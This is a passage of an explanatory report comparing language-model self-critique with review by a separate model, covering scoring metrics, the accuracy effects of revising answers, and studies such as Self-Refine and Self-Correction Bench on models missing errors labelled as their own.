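# Self-critique by the authoring model compared with attack by a separate agent

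## The two arrangements and how they differ

Large language models make mistakes when they write text or computer code, and developers often use a language model to look for them. In self-critique, the model that wrote the draft reviews it in the same conversation. In the other arrangement, a separate attacker reviews the draft. The attacker may be a fresh copy of the same model or a different model. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the research, concluded that self-critique with no outside information often fails to improve the work. This is one reason to use a separate attacker.

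In the rest of this report, "author" means the copy of the model that wrote the work. A "reviewer" is any copy or model that judges the work, including the author when it judges its own draft. An "attacker" is a reviewer told to find flaws rather than give a balanced assessment.

### What a model works from

A model stores what it learned in training in its weights, a large set of numbers that stay fixed while people use it. Everything else it can draw on has to be in its context window, the text it can refer to while it writes a response. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* compares the window to a "working memory". The windows of Anthropic's newer Claude models hold up to a million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). That is about three copies of *Moby-Dick*, according to Anthropic's tutorial *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*.

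A session is one conversation. Each new message goes to the model together with everything before it, so a model reviewing its work in the same session has the original instructions and its earlier drafts in its context window. On recent Claude models, the window also keeps the reasoning the model wrote before answering; on many older ones, the software removes that reasoning from earlier turns. This material is the work's production history. A fresh session starts without it, though some products insert saved notes from past conversations.

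An instance is one run of a model on one session's text. Two instances of the same model have identical weights, but they differ in what their context windows contain, and most systems choose each token partly at random. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 are two models with different weights, but they belong to one model family because they come from the same developer and share much of their training.

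The window also records who wrote each message. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that the model receives a chat as a single sequence of tokens, in which special markers show where each message starts and whose it is. The usual labels are "user" for the person, "assistant" for the model and "system" for standing instructions, and many systems add one for tool output. A label is only a few tokens long, and an experimenter can put the same code under any of them.

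### One bug and two attackers

Suppose a user asks a model for a Python function that counts working days. The author reasons that Python numbers the days of the week up to 6, for Sunday, and that a working day is therefore any day below 6. It writes this:

```python
def working_days(start, end):
    """Count the days from Monday to Friday, including both end dates."""
    count = 0
    day = start
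    while day <= end:
        if day.weekday() < 6:
            count += 1
        day += timedelta(days=1)
    return count
```

Python numbers Monday as 0 and Saturday as 5, so the test wrongly includes Saturdays. For the week from Monday, December 7 to Sunday, December 13, 2026, the function returns 6 instead of 5. Replacing the 6 in the test with a 5 fixes this.

For self-critique, the user types a further message in the same session: "Attack the function you just wrote. List every kind of input for which it returns the wrong number." The author's context window still contains its own argument that any day below 6 is a working day. For the separate attacker, the user opens a fresh session, gives the same instruction with "the function below" in place of "the function you just wrote", and pastes in the code. This attacker has to work out how the days are numbered. It also lacks any useful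 information from the first session. If the user had mentioned there that the firm works on Saturdays, the author's context would show that the description in the code was wrong and the count right, while the separate attacker would report a bug.

Both arrangements are in common use. The guide to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, recommends that a reviewer in a fresh context see only the changed lines and the criteria for judging them, not the reasoning behind the change. UT Austin's 2026 course slides, *Sequential subagents*, contrast the two arrangements. The same-session prompt is "Review the change you just made. Did you miss anything?", and the fresh-session prompt asks for "only actionable findings" on a file of changes. The difference in wording is harmless in a lesson, but an experiment using these prompts could not separate its effect from that of the session.

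### Six things that can change

Between a first draft and the verdict of a separate attacker, as many as six things can change.

| What can change | In the working-days example | How to change it alone |
|---|---|---|
| A further pass | A model goes over the code a second time | Ask the author for another look, with no order to attack |
| The order to attack | The prompt demands inputs that break the function | Give one reviewer the same code with a neutral request and with a hostile one |
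| The speaker label | The code moves from an assistant message to a user message | Move the same text between labels and leave the rest of the window alone |
| The production history | The author's mistaken reasoning about weekdays disappears | Keep the model, prompt and label, and remove the earlier conversation |
| The weights | Another model reads the code | Send identical input to two models |
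| Training or evidence | The attacker has practised finding bugs, or can run the function on a real week | Compare a model before and after such training, or with and without the test result |

The last two rows overlap, because training a model to criticise also changes its weights. They are still worth separating, because a different general-purpose model may have different blind spots without being a better critic, and a test result can help a reviewer that shares the author's weights.

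Suppose a team compares two reviewers on 100 functions with the Saturday bug. The author, asked to "check the code", catches the bug in 30. A model from another company, in a fresh session, told to find every fault and able to run the code, catches it in 70. These totals can't show which difference caused the gap, because the two reviewers differed in everything on the list except the further pass. The team might pay for a second company's model when perhaps the author would also have caught 70 if it could run the code. To find out, the team would need a third condition, in which the author runs the code, and probably several more. The effects also may not add up, since being able to run code may do little for a reviewer that hasn't been told to look for failures.

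Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, set up four conditions to separate some of these differences, all with Claude Opus 4.6. One reviewer had the full production history, and another had that history plus its own first review, so the second made an additional pass. Two more worked in fresh sessions, one with the work and the prompt that had produced it, and the other with only the work. However, moving to a fresh session changes the speaker label as well as the history, because the work no longer appears as the model's own output. One pair of conditions also differed in the language of the review.

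Kamoi and colleagues distinguish intrinsic self-correction, where the authoring model revises its answer without outside information, from correction with external feedback such as a test result or a retrieved document. They call a comparison unfair if the reviewer can use a search engine that the author could have used but did not. The improvement may come from the search, and a first draft written with the same search might have been just as good. They also exclude tests in which a second model does the correcting, because these cannot show whether a model can improve its own answers. Such tests can still show whether the whole system beats another method, which is often what a developer wants to know.

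### Scoring a reviewer

To measure how well a reviewer finds mistakes, an experimenter needs to know which mistakes the work contains. The experimenter can insert errors into the work, which are called planted errors. Alternatively, the experimenter can collect natural errors, which the author made without being led to, and locate them by some other means.

Say that a program contains 5 planted errors, and a reviewer makes 4 reports, of which 2 describe planted errors and 2 are false alarms. Precision is the share of reports that are right, here 2 out of 4, or 50%. Recall is the share of errors that the reviewer found, here 2 out of 5, or 40%. F1 combines the two:

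F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.9 ≈ 44%

The F1 formula pulls the result towards the lower of precision and recall. A reviewer that made 50 reports, including all 5 errors, would have 100% recall and 10% precision. The plain average of the two is 55%, but F1 is only 18%. This matters especially for attackers because Anthropic's guide warns that a reviewer told to find gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound.

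Actual scores can be lower than those in the example. Song planted 5 errors in each of 30 pieces of work, which included code, technical documents and presentation scripts. A single review in the original session produced an average of 5.6 reports per piece, of which 1.4 matched a planted error. Precision was 26.2%, recall 28.3% and F1 27.1%. A fresh session reached an F1 of 28.6%, but the difference is too small to be reliable. The precision figure probably understates the reviewer's precision somewhat, because a report had to match a planted error in place and wording to count as correct. A real error that Song hadn't planted would therefore count as a false alarm.

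### Finding a flaw and ending with better work

A good F1 score does not guarantee a better program. Kamoi and colleagues divide self-correction into three stages, an initial response, feedback on it and a refined response, and the last stage can go wrong. A separate attacker might report the Saturday bug correctly, but the author might repair it by excluding Fridays as well. Or the attacker might object to a function that works, and the author might accept the objection and break the function.

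Studies of the final result count both fixes (failing work that passes after the review) and regressions (passing work that fails after it). If 70 of 100 functions pass their tests before the review, and the review leads to 8 fixes and 10 regressions, only 68 pass afterwards, so the code is worse even though the reviewer found real bugs.

Some systems skip the repair and use the reviewer as a filter, keeping only the answers it accepts. Verifier gain is the share of accepted answers that are correct, minus the share of all answers that were correct before any checking. If 60 of 100 answers are correct, and a reviewer accepts 50 of which 40 are correct, the gain is 80% minus 60%, or 20 percentage points. The filter also rejects 20 correct answers, which verifier gain does not count.

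### Self-Refine and current practice

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known version of the loop of generating, criticising and revising. One model did all three jobs under three different prompts, for up to four rounds. The revising step received all earlier drafts and feedback, but the criticising step received only the task and the latest draft, so even in this classic form of self-critique the critic did not see the full production history. The gains were uneven across seven tasks. With GPT-4, the share of programs that the model sped up rose from 27.3% to 36.0%, and its preference score for dialogue, with GPT-4 also as the judge, rose from 25.4% to 74.6%. Its mathematics score rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. The difficulty in mathematics was detecting errors. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, and the gains exceeded 5 points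 when an outside source could identify the wrong answers. Madaan and colleagues also read 35 failures from mathematics and code by hand. The feedback put the error in the wrong place in 33% of them and proposed an unsuitable repair in 61%, while only 6% came from a bad revision after good feedback. To test whether the gains came only from extra attempts, they compared the refined output with four separate first drafts, and human judges still preferred the refined version. Kamoi and colleagues object that the prompts for the first drafts were weak, which would leave more room for improvement than a well-prompted model has.

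Reviews of this general kind are now common in software companies. Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that...*, reported on a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom completed it. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. Of the respondents, 47% said that their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. This figure does not separate agents that review code in the session where they wrote it from agents that hand it to a fresh copy. 82% of respondents said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it becomes part of the product.

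## Self-critique without outside information

An author reviewing its own draft has to detect that something is wrong, locate the mistake and repair it. For the working-days function, it has to notice that the count can come out too high, trace this to the test for days below 6, and change the 6 to a 5. If any of these steps fails, the bug usually stays. A review can also break a function that works.

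### Adding up repairs and damage

Whether a review helps overall depends on how many answers were right to begin with. Let A be the share of answers that are right before the review, f the share of wrong answers that the author repairs, and b the share of right answers that it breaks. Wrong answers make up 1 − A of the total, so:

change in accuracy = f(1 − A) − bA

Suppose a model reviewing its own answers corrects 15% of the wrong ones and changes 5% of the right ones to wrong. If 80 of 100 answers are right at the start, it corrects 3 of the 20 wrong answers and loses 4 of the 80 right ones, so accuracy falls by 1 point. If only 50 are right, it corrects 7.5 on average and loses 2.5, a gain of 5 points. Accuracy doesn't change when A = f/(f + b), where A is the starting accuracy, f is the share of wrong answers corrected, and b is the share of right answers lost. Here, that is 75%.

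The author could do better by revising only the answers it doubts. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, worked out when this raises accuracy. If f and b are the same for doubtful answers as for the rest, the author must doubt its wrong answers at more than bA / [f(1 − A)] times the rate at which it doubts its right ones. With 80 right answers, that factor is 4/3. An author that doubted 60% of its wrong answers and 30% of its right ones would repair 1.8 and break 1.2, turning the loss of 1 point into a gain of 0.6.

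### Losses in the 2023 experiments

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured the accuracy of four models, now several generations old, before and after self-critique on three sets of questions. GSM8K has 1,319 school mathematics problems, and CommonSenseQA has 1,221 multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The 100 HotpotQA questions required the models to combine several facts from memory. GPT-3.5 answered every question, while the other models answered a random sample of 200 from each of the two larger sets.

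GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered each GSM8K and CommonSenseQA question and then received the prompt "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer." They then received a third prompt for an improved answer based on the problems they found. Each model went through two rounds of this process.

| Model | Questions | First answer | After one round | After two rounds | When known answers decided when to stop |
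|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% | 59.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | GSM8K | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% | – |
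| GPT-4-Turbo | CommonSenseQA | 84.0% | 81.5% | 83.0% | – |
| Llama 2 | GSM8K | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% | – |
| Llama 2 | CommonSenseQA | 64.0% | 37.5% | 36.5% | – |

When the models critiqued themselves without access to the known answers, accuracy never rose above its starting value. Some of the smaller drops could be chance. For example, GPT-4-Turbo's fall from 84% to 83% is a difference of two questions out of 200. Larger drops, such as GPT-3.5's fall from 75.8% to 38.1% on CommonSenseQA, are too big to be chance.

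Earlier studies had reported gains on the same benchmarks, and the last column shows where these came from. The experimenters compared each answer with the known right answer and stopped the review as soon as the two matched. The author therefore could not turn a right answer into a wrong one, which sets b to zero in the formula and means accuracy cannot fall. Huang and colleagues also got gains with this rule, but the gains vanished once the model had to decide for itself whether to keep an answer.

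Even random guessing would benefit from such a rule. Each CommonSenseQA question has five options. Suppose a program started with GPT-3.5's first answers and replaced any wrong answer with a random untried option, for up to two rounds. Accuracy would rise from 75.8% to about 88%, close to the 89.7% that GPT-3.5 reached by reviewing its answers.

Huang and colleagues attributed the losses mainly to the models' inability to reliably judge whether their own reasoning was right. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer 74.7% of the time. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse. One question was how much a man spends in 30 days if he eats 2 yogurts a day and 4 yogurts cost $5. GPT-3.5 correctly answered $75, but when told to find problems, it halved the cost a second time and changed the answer to $37.50. In CommonSenseQA, the wrong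 options often look relevant, so it is easy to justify switching to one. When asked what thrusting a sharp sword at a person would result in, GPT-3.5 switched from "puncture wound" to "competition", with the explanation that fencers normally use blunt swords.

The instruction to find problems implies that there are some, so Huang and colleagues also tried more neutral wordings. In the mildest, they asked the model to verify whether its answer was correct and to explain why. With this prompt, GPT-4-Turbo ended only one question below its starting score on each set. Llama 2's score on GSM8K still fell from 62.0% to 41.5%. Better wording made the losses smaller for these models but did not raise their scores above their starting level.

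A weak first prompt can also make self-critique look useful. In one of the tasks used to test Self-Refine, the model had to write text containing 20 to 30 given words. It was not clearly told in the first prompt to include all the words, but in the feedback prompt it was asked which were missing. With self-critique, the share of words included rose from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement into the first prompt, GPT-3.5 included 81.8% of the words without review, and self-critique then lowered this to 75.1%.

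### Finding the mistake

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested finding mistakes separately from correcting them. They collected step-by-step solutions in which language models had made mistakes on five kinds of problem, including sorting words, doing multistep arithmetic and tracking objects as they change places. Several leading models of the time generally struggled to identify the first wrong step, even where the error was unambiguous. When the researchers gave a model the true location of the mistake, it could retry from that step, and results improved across the five tasks. This suggests that finding mistakes was a bigger obstacle than correcting them, but an authoring model working alone couldn't use this method, because the true location is outside information.

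More recent models seem to be better at finding mistakes. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) repeats the test with reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. These models showed an emerging ability to identify errors on tasks where conventional models had done poorly.

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) measured how well three older models detected and repaired their own mistakes. Each model attempted 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems. For each wrong solution, Li asked the model whether the solution was correct and, separately, asked it to check and correct the solution. In another condition, the model also received a self-generated hint about where the mistake was.

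| Model | Wrong answers | Recognised as wrong | Repaired without a hint | Repaired with its own hint | Repaired within three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% | 15.5% | 67.9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% | 12.8% | 60.8% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% | 26.7% | 20.0% |

Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 10% of its wrong answers but repaired 29%. It probably repaired some of them by solving the problem again, without detecting a mistake. GPT-3.5 recognised far more of its errors but repaired slightly fewer. Its detection rate is hard to interpret because Li tested only wrong answers, so a model that called every answer wrong would score 100%.

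The hints lowered the repair rate of GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku by almost half or more, perhaps because the hints often pointed to the wrong place. DeepSeek-Chat's repairs rose from 5 to 8 out of 30 with hints, although Li writes that hints hurt all the models. The high figures for three rounds have the same weakness as the earlier experiments with known answers. The test contained only answers that were wrong at the start, so the extra rounds could not break correct ones.

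### Tasks where checking is easy

The survey by Kamoi and colleagues, which mainly covers work up to May 2024, also identifies feedback as the bottleneck. Models could refine their answers when they had reliable feedback, but had trouble generating it themselves. Self-correction worked when models had a good outside source of feedback, such as a program that runs the code, or after large-scale training for the purpose. Kamoi and colleagues found no reliable evidence that it worked on general tasks with prompting alone. They traced the reported gains in four well-known studies to the use of known correct answers or to weak first prompts. In one of these studies, the model removed harmful content during the review, but the first prompt had not asked it to avoid such content.

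The exceptions were tasks in which checking an answer is much easier than producing it. If a model has to name politicians born in New York, for instance, it can check each name with a separate question. In a method called Chain-of-Verification, the model writes questions about the facts in its draft, answers them separately, and uses the answers to revise the draft. Another example is the Game of 24, in which the player must reach 24 from four given numbers using basic arithmetic. A solution may take many attempts to find but only a single calculation to check.

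However, an easy check does not help if the model carries it out badly. The negative results in the survey include 2023 work by Stechly and colleagues on graph colouring and by Valmeekam and colleagues on planning. Graph colouring means colouring the points of a network so that no two linked points have the same colour. Anyone can check a solution link by link, yet self-critique did not improve the results that models achieved at that time.

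Newer models have done much better on a related kind of puzzle. In a satisfiability (SAT) problem, the solver must find values that meet every condition in a list, such as "x1 is true or x15 is false". Finding the values can require a long search, but checking them is simple. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave 234 of these problems to five models. Self-critique raised accuracy from 34.6% to 65.0% for Mistral Large and from 78.6% to 92.7% for DeepSeek V3.1. Averaged across the five models, it removed about two thirds of the errors.

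The other tests included the reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Extra Hard and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which require expert knowledge. The table gives the results for two of the models, with Stav and colleagues' counts converted into the f and b of the formula. The Gemini Pro rows combine Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which took only the last test.

| Model | Test | Before | After | Wrong answers repaired (f) | Right answers broken (b) |
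|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | SAT | 75.6% | 93.6% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | BIG-Bench Extra Hard, open answers | 28.8% | 31.9% | 14% | 24% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | BIG-Bench Extra Hard, multiple choice | 35.0% | 34.5% | 20% | 38% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 11.0% | 13.5% | 12% | 77% |
| Gemini Pro | SAT | 97.0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini Pro | BIG-Bench Extra Hard, open answers | 80.9% | 82.3% | 9% | 0.5% |
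| Gemini Pro | BIG-Bench Extra Hard, multiple choice | 84.0% | 85.1% | 25% | 3% |
| Gemini Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 34.2% | 35.4% | 16% | 27% |

On SAT, neither model changed a right answer to a wrong one. On Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Haiku 4.5 did so for 77% of its right answers but still gained 2.5 points, because it had few right answers to begin with. That gain was not statistically significant and does not suggest that the model could distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. With the same f and b, a model that started at 50% would lose about 32 points.

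Stav and colleagues also had two other models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, rate the 23 tasks in BIG-Bench Extra Hard on how easy their answers are to check and how much reasoning they need. The average gain from self-critique had a correlation of 0.65 with ease of checking and 0.54 with reasoning (1 would mean that the two rankings were identical). Self-critique gained 16.2 points on zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues who owns what, and lost 4.3 points on film recommendations, which rated low on both measures. But the ratings match the gains only loosely. Zebra puzzles rated below the middle for ease of checking, and the task rated easiest to check, completing sequences of brackets, gained only 3.1 points.

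A model reviewing its own work has little to check it against when the task has no clear right answer. In the word game Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words and away from others. On review, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in 98.7% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The other four models replaced their clues less often, and their scores rose.

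Some of the gain on SAT may have come from the prompts. The reviewing prompt told the model to check the conditions one by one, while the first prompt only asked for values that met them all. As with the word-list task, a first prompt that asked for the same check might have removed some of the errors. The reviewing prompts also presented the draft as a "proposed solution" or, in two of the word games, as a suggestion from another player, so the model wasn't reviewing text labelled as its own, as it would in ordinary self-critique. Stav and colleagues also did not compare the review with spending the same effort on several new attempts and taking the most common answer. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, debate between copies of a model did worse than that method.

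### Strong authors have less to gain

DeepSeek-Chat had the most accurate first answers in Li's experiment, with 94% correct, but repaired the smallest share of its errors. Li calls this the accuracy-correction paradox. Li proposes that weaker models make more calculation errors, which they can fix by looking again, while a strong model's remaining errors tend to come from misunderstanding the problem. Calculation errors made up 62% of GPT-3.5's mistakes but only 22% of DeepSeek-Chat's.

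The explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. DeepSeek-Chat made only 30 errors, and the 95% confidence interval for its repair rate runs from 6% to 35%, which includes the rates of both other models. The models also classified their own mistakes. They failed on different problems, so the ones DeepSeek-Chat failed on may have been harder.

Even if a strong author repaired errors as well as a weak one, it would have fewer errors to repair and more right answers to break. DeepSeek-Chat repaired 5 of its 30 wrong answers, so breaking 5 of its 470 right ones, or about 1%, would cancel the gain. Li did not measure how many it broke.

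*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduced CorrectBench, a benchmark that compares 11 self-correction methods, some of which use search engines or other tools. Many methods that relied only on the model improved average accuracy, but models with strong reasoning gained less. DeepSeek-V3, for example, stayed close to its starting score on most tests. A better first prompt could also improve accuracy as much as a review did. On GSM8K, asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the average from 86.5% to 92.0%, slightly above the 91.7% that Self-Refine reached.

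Tie and colleagues also found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using Chain-of-Verification, repaired 40.8% of wrong answers and broke 7.5% of right ones. Those rates would produce a gain for any authoring model with a starting accuracy below about 84%. The gain would vary widely between tests. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet starts at 32.3%, and the repair and damage rates for that test imply a gain of about 19 points. On AQUA, a mathematics test, it starts at 81.3%, and the rates for that test imply a gain of a quarter of a point. These are rough estimates because the answers under review came from different models, not only Claude.

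### Repaired formats that look like repaired reasoning

Among the CorrectBench methods that needed no extra training, the largest average improvement was also on GPQA, where Self-Refine raised average accuracy from 18.6% to 40.7%. But GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. The starting score was well below that, which suggests a problem other than poor reasoning, perhaps that the scoring program could not read some of the answers. Self-Refine's prompts also contained worked examples that the ordinary prompt lacked.

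Self-review can raise measured accuracy without correcting any reasoning, because it gives the model another chance to finish a response. To score thousands of responses, researchers usually have a program extract the final answer from each one. The program counts a response as wrong if the model reaches its length limit before stating an answer or uses the wrong format. Suppose 100 responses contain 60 right answers, 25 wrong ones and 15 that break off before the end. If 10 of those 15 state the right answer after review, accuracy rises from 60% to 70%.

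Chen and colleagues split the effect of self-critique into parts to see how often this happens. One part comes from responses that the program could read both before and after the review, where the answer itself may have changed. The rest comes from responses that became readable or unreadable. They tested small models, with 0.8 to 12 billion parameters, on 29 combinations of model and task. In 12 of the combinations, at least 5% of the first answers were unreadable, and there the changes in readability generally had a larger effect than the changes in answers.

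Format problems can make self-critique look harmful as well as helpful. When prompts often caused the revised response to break off, self-critique seemed to do harm. After Chen and colleagues fixed the prompts, most of the remaining unreadable answers were first answers, and self-critique seemed to help the same models on the same tasks. Changed answers had only a small effect both before and after the fix. Some of the losses reported in 2023 could have a similar cause, although Huang and colleagues had added format instructions to the GSM8K and CommonSenseQA prompts to make scoring more precise.

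A response that becomes readable might also contain a real correction. To test this, Chen and colleagues made the models state a final answer from the reasoning they had already written, allowing only valid characters. This closed a median of 71% of the gap between the total effect and the effect of changed answers. Some of the gap remained in the two cases with the largest effects, so format may not explain all of it.

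The smallest models, with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, changed their actual answers fairly often, frequently for the worse. Models with 4 to 12 billion parameters rarely did. Chen and colleagues also ran five tests on two much larger models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Apparent gains reached 27.5 points, but the net effect of changed answers was exactly zero in all five tests. These results are weak evidence about normal use, because in four of the tests at least a quarter of the first or revised answers were unreadable.

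Revising only the answers a model was unsure of did not help much either. The smallest models made many errors, but their confidence was a poor predictor of which answers were wrong. The larger models' confidence was more useful, but they changed too few answers to gain much. Only one combination of model and task looked even marginally promising, and its gain on held-out test questions was negligible.

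## The same error under a different speaker label

A model may miss its own mistakes because it doesn't know enough to spot them, or it may know enough but treat text differently when that text is labeled as its own. An experimenter can test which is true by showing the model the same mistake once in an assistant message and once in a user message. If the model fixes the mistake only in the user message, it evidently knows how to fix it.

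### Planted errors as the user's words and the model's

Tsui's Self-Correction Bench, which first appeared in 2025, makes this comparison with planted errors. It has three datasets:

- SCLI5 contains 286 very easy questions with wrong answers, such as "3" for 1 + 1 or "C" for the letter after A.
- GSM8K-SC contains 1,313 school mathematics problems. A language model inserted one mistake into each worked solution and carried it through to a wrong final answer.
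- PRM800K-SC contains 448 harder problems with more realistic mistakes. In one, a committee of 5 Democrats, 5 Republicans and 1 independent sits at a round table with each party together. The solution counts 60 ways to arrange each large party instead of 120, and so gets 7,200 seatings instead of 28,800.

In the external version of each problem, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong solution, and the model replies. In the internal version, the user's message contains only the question. The wrong solution stands at the start of the assistant message, and the model continues from where it stops. Another model then judges whether the response arrives at the right answer. Tsui defines the blind spot as the share of external accuracy that disappears when the error carries the model's own label:

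blind spot = (external accuracy − internal accuracy) / external accuracy

Claude Sonnet 4, for example, correctly answered 97.4% of the GSM8K-SC problems when the mistake was in the user's message and 65.5% when it was in its own. Its blind spot is that 31.9-point drop divided by 97.4, or about 33%.

The main test covered 14 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) that did not reason at length before answering. Their average blind spot was 64.5%. The table gives their average accuracy, including when Tsui added the word "Wait" after the mistake attributed to the model.

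| Dataset | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's message | Error in the model's message, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K-SC | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| PRM800K-SC | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Correction rates varied widely between models. On SCLI5, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the errors in its own message, while Qwen3-14B corrected 1 of 286. The gap between correcting a user's errors and correcting the model's own also appeared outside mathematics. On object-tracking problems that Tyen and colleagues collected, Llama 3.3 70B reached the right answer in 93.1% of cases when the faulty reasoning was in the user's message and in 12.7% when it was in its own.

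The two versions differ in slightly more than the speaker label. The model starts a new message in the external version but is partway through one in the internal version, where the most likely continuation of a finished solution may be to stop. In ordinary self-critique, the model also starts a new message, after being asked to look for problems. The 64.5% therefore measures how rarely these models correct themselves unprompted, and they could do better when asked.

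### "Wait", retraining and steering

Adding "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, from 64.5% to about 7%. "But" and "However" helped less, raising accuracy on GSM8K-SC from 18.3% to about 61% and 60%, respectively. None of these words identifies the mistake, so at least for these errors, the models must already have had the knowledge to correct them.

However, the word "Wait" hints that something is wrong, and in these datasets something always was, so the scores can't measure how often it would make a model abandon a right answer. That rate is the b in the formula for the change in accuracy. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) tested a related prompt on four open-weight models by inserting uncertainty, expressed as percentages, into their reasoning. The insertions steered the models away from wrong paths, but even when the experimenters located the error for them,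 the models solved fewer than 40% of the problems.

Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. Developers train models on example answers and on people's preferences between answers, and both favour polished text. A model therefore sees few assistant messages that contain a mistake followed by a correction. To test this explanation, Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included such corrections. More than 98% of the examples came from outside mathematics, yet the model's blind spot on the three datasets fell by 76%. On GSM8K-SC, the model corrected 36.3% of the errors in its own message, up from 1.9%, and its blind spot fell from 97% to 35%. Part of that fall came from a drop in external accuracy on the same problems, from 65.2% to 55.6%. If external accuracy had not changed, the blind spot would still have fallen to 44%.

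Tsui also looked for the effect of the label inside the model. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Tsui found a pattern in the activations, or direction, that differed between errors in the user's message and errors in the model's. Tsui then used activation steering, which adds or subtracts such a pattern while the model runs, to push the activations for the model's own error towards those for a user's error without changing the input.

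On GSM8K-SC, the strongest push raised Llama 3.1 8B's correction rate from 1.9% to 31.4% and Qwen2.5-7B's from 19.0% to 60.8%. Random pushes of the same size left both rates almost unchanged. The direction therefore has a causal effect on correction, although steering recovered only about half the gap to external accuracy (47% for Llama and 59% for Qwen). The direction calculated from GSM8K-SC also worked on the harder PRM800K-SC problems. On SCLI5, however, Qwen2.5-7B did no better than with a random push, and Llama 3.1 8B's correction rate rose to 48.6% but fell to 27.3% when Tsui pushed harder.

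"Wait" barely moved the activations along this direction, so it seems to work by a different mechanism. Tsui suggests that models learn from ordinary text that such words often come before someone reconsiders.

Research on other internal signals also suggests that models contain information about their errors that their answers don't show. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) found activations that predicted whether a model would recognise an answer as wrong, even after accounting for the model's stated confidence. These activations also predicted which errors the model could correct, which nothing in its visible behaviour did.

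### Natural errors and reasoning models

A planted error is often one the model would not have made itself. When the model does make an error, the cause may be a gap in its knowledge, and that gap remains when the same error appears in a user's message.

Tsui tested this with natural errors by three small models. When the models saw their own uncorrected errors under the user's label, they caught between 4.3% and 10.8%, depending on the model and the source of the problems. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, caught about 6 of its 138 mathematical errors from one source and 14 of its 130 factual errors. It had corrected 65.2% of the planted errors in GSM8K-SC under the same label.

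Tsui treats these figures as a lower bound on the share of errors that a model had the knowledge to catch. A model that misses an error in a user's message might still catch it when it is presented another way. The figures also depend on difficulty, since excluding the two sets of olympiad-level problems raised the rates on one source from 6–10% to 10–13%. But the models had already let all these errors stand, and they might have caught a few of them on a second look under the original label too, so the figures are not a lower bound on the effect of the label itself.

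Suppose an authoring model gets 30 of 100 answers wrong without detecting the errors. At Tsui's rates, moving its work into a user message would expose 1 to 3 of the 30 errors. That is a small gain compared with the gap on planted errors, although larger models might do better.

The same caution applies to the success of the retraining, because Tsui measured it on planted errors. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports that practice on planted errors did not teach models to correct their own errors, even when the planted ones covered a wide range of plausible mistakes.

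Reasoning models mostly had a small blind spot or none. A version of Llama 3.3 70B trained on 600,000 reasoning examples did slightly better on GSM8K-SC when the error was its own (91.6%) than when it was the user's (88.9%). Qwen3-14B allows the most direct comparison because it can run with or without extended reasoning. On average across the datasets, it corrected 11.7% of the errors in its own message without extended reasoning and 84.3% with it. The weights were identical, so a fixed limit on what the model knows can't explain the difference. When "Wait" was added, the model corrected 86.8% without extended reasoning.

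Many reasoning models in effect add the word "Wait" themselves. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a Microsoft model, began 86% of its SCLI5 responses with it. But reasoning training does not always remove the blind spot. A smaller Llama model with the same reasoning training as the 70B version still had a blind spot of 49% on SCLI5.

### Naming the mistake without changing the answer

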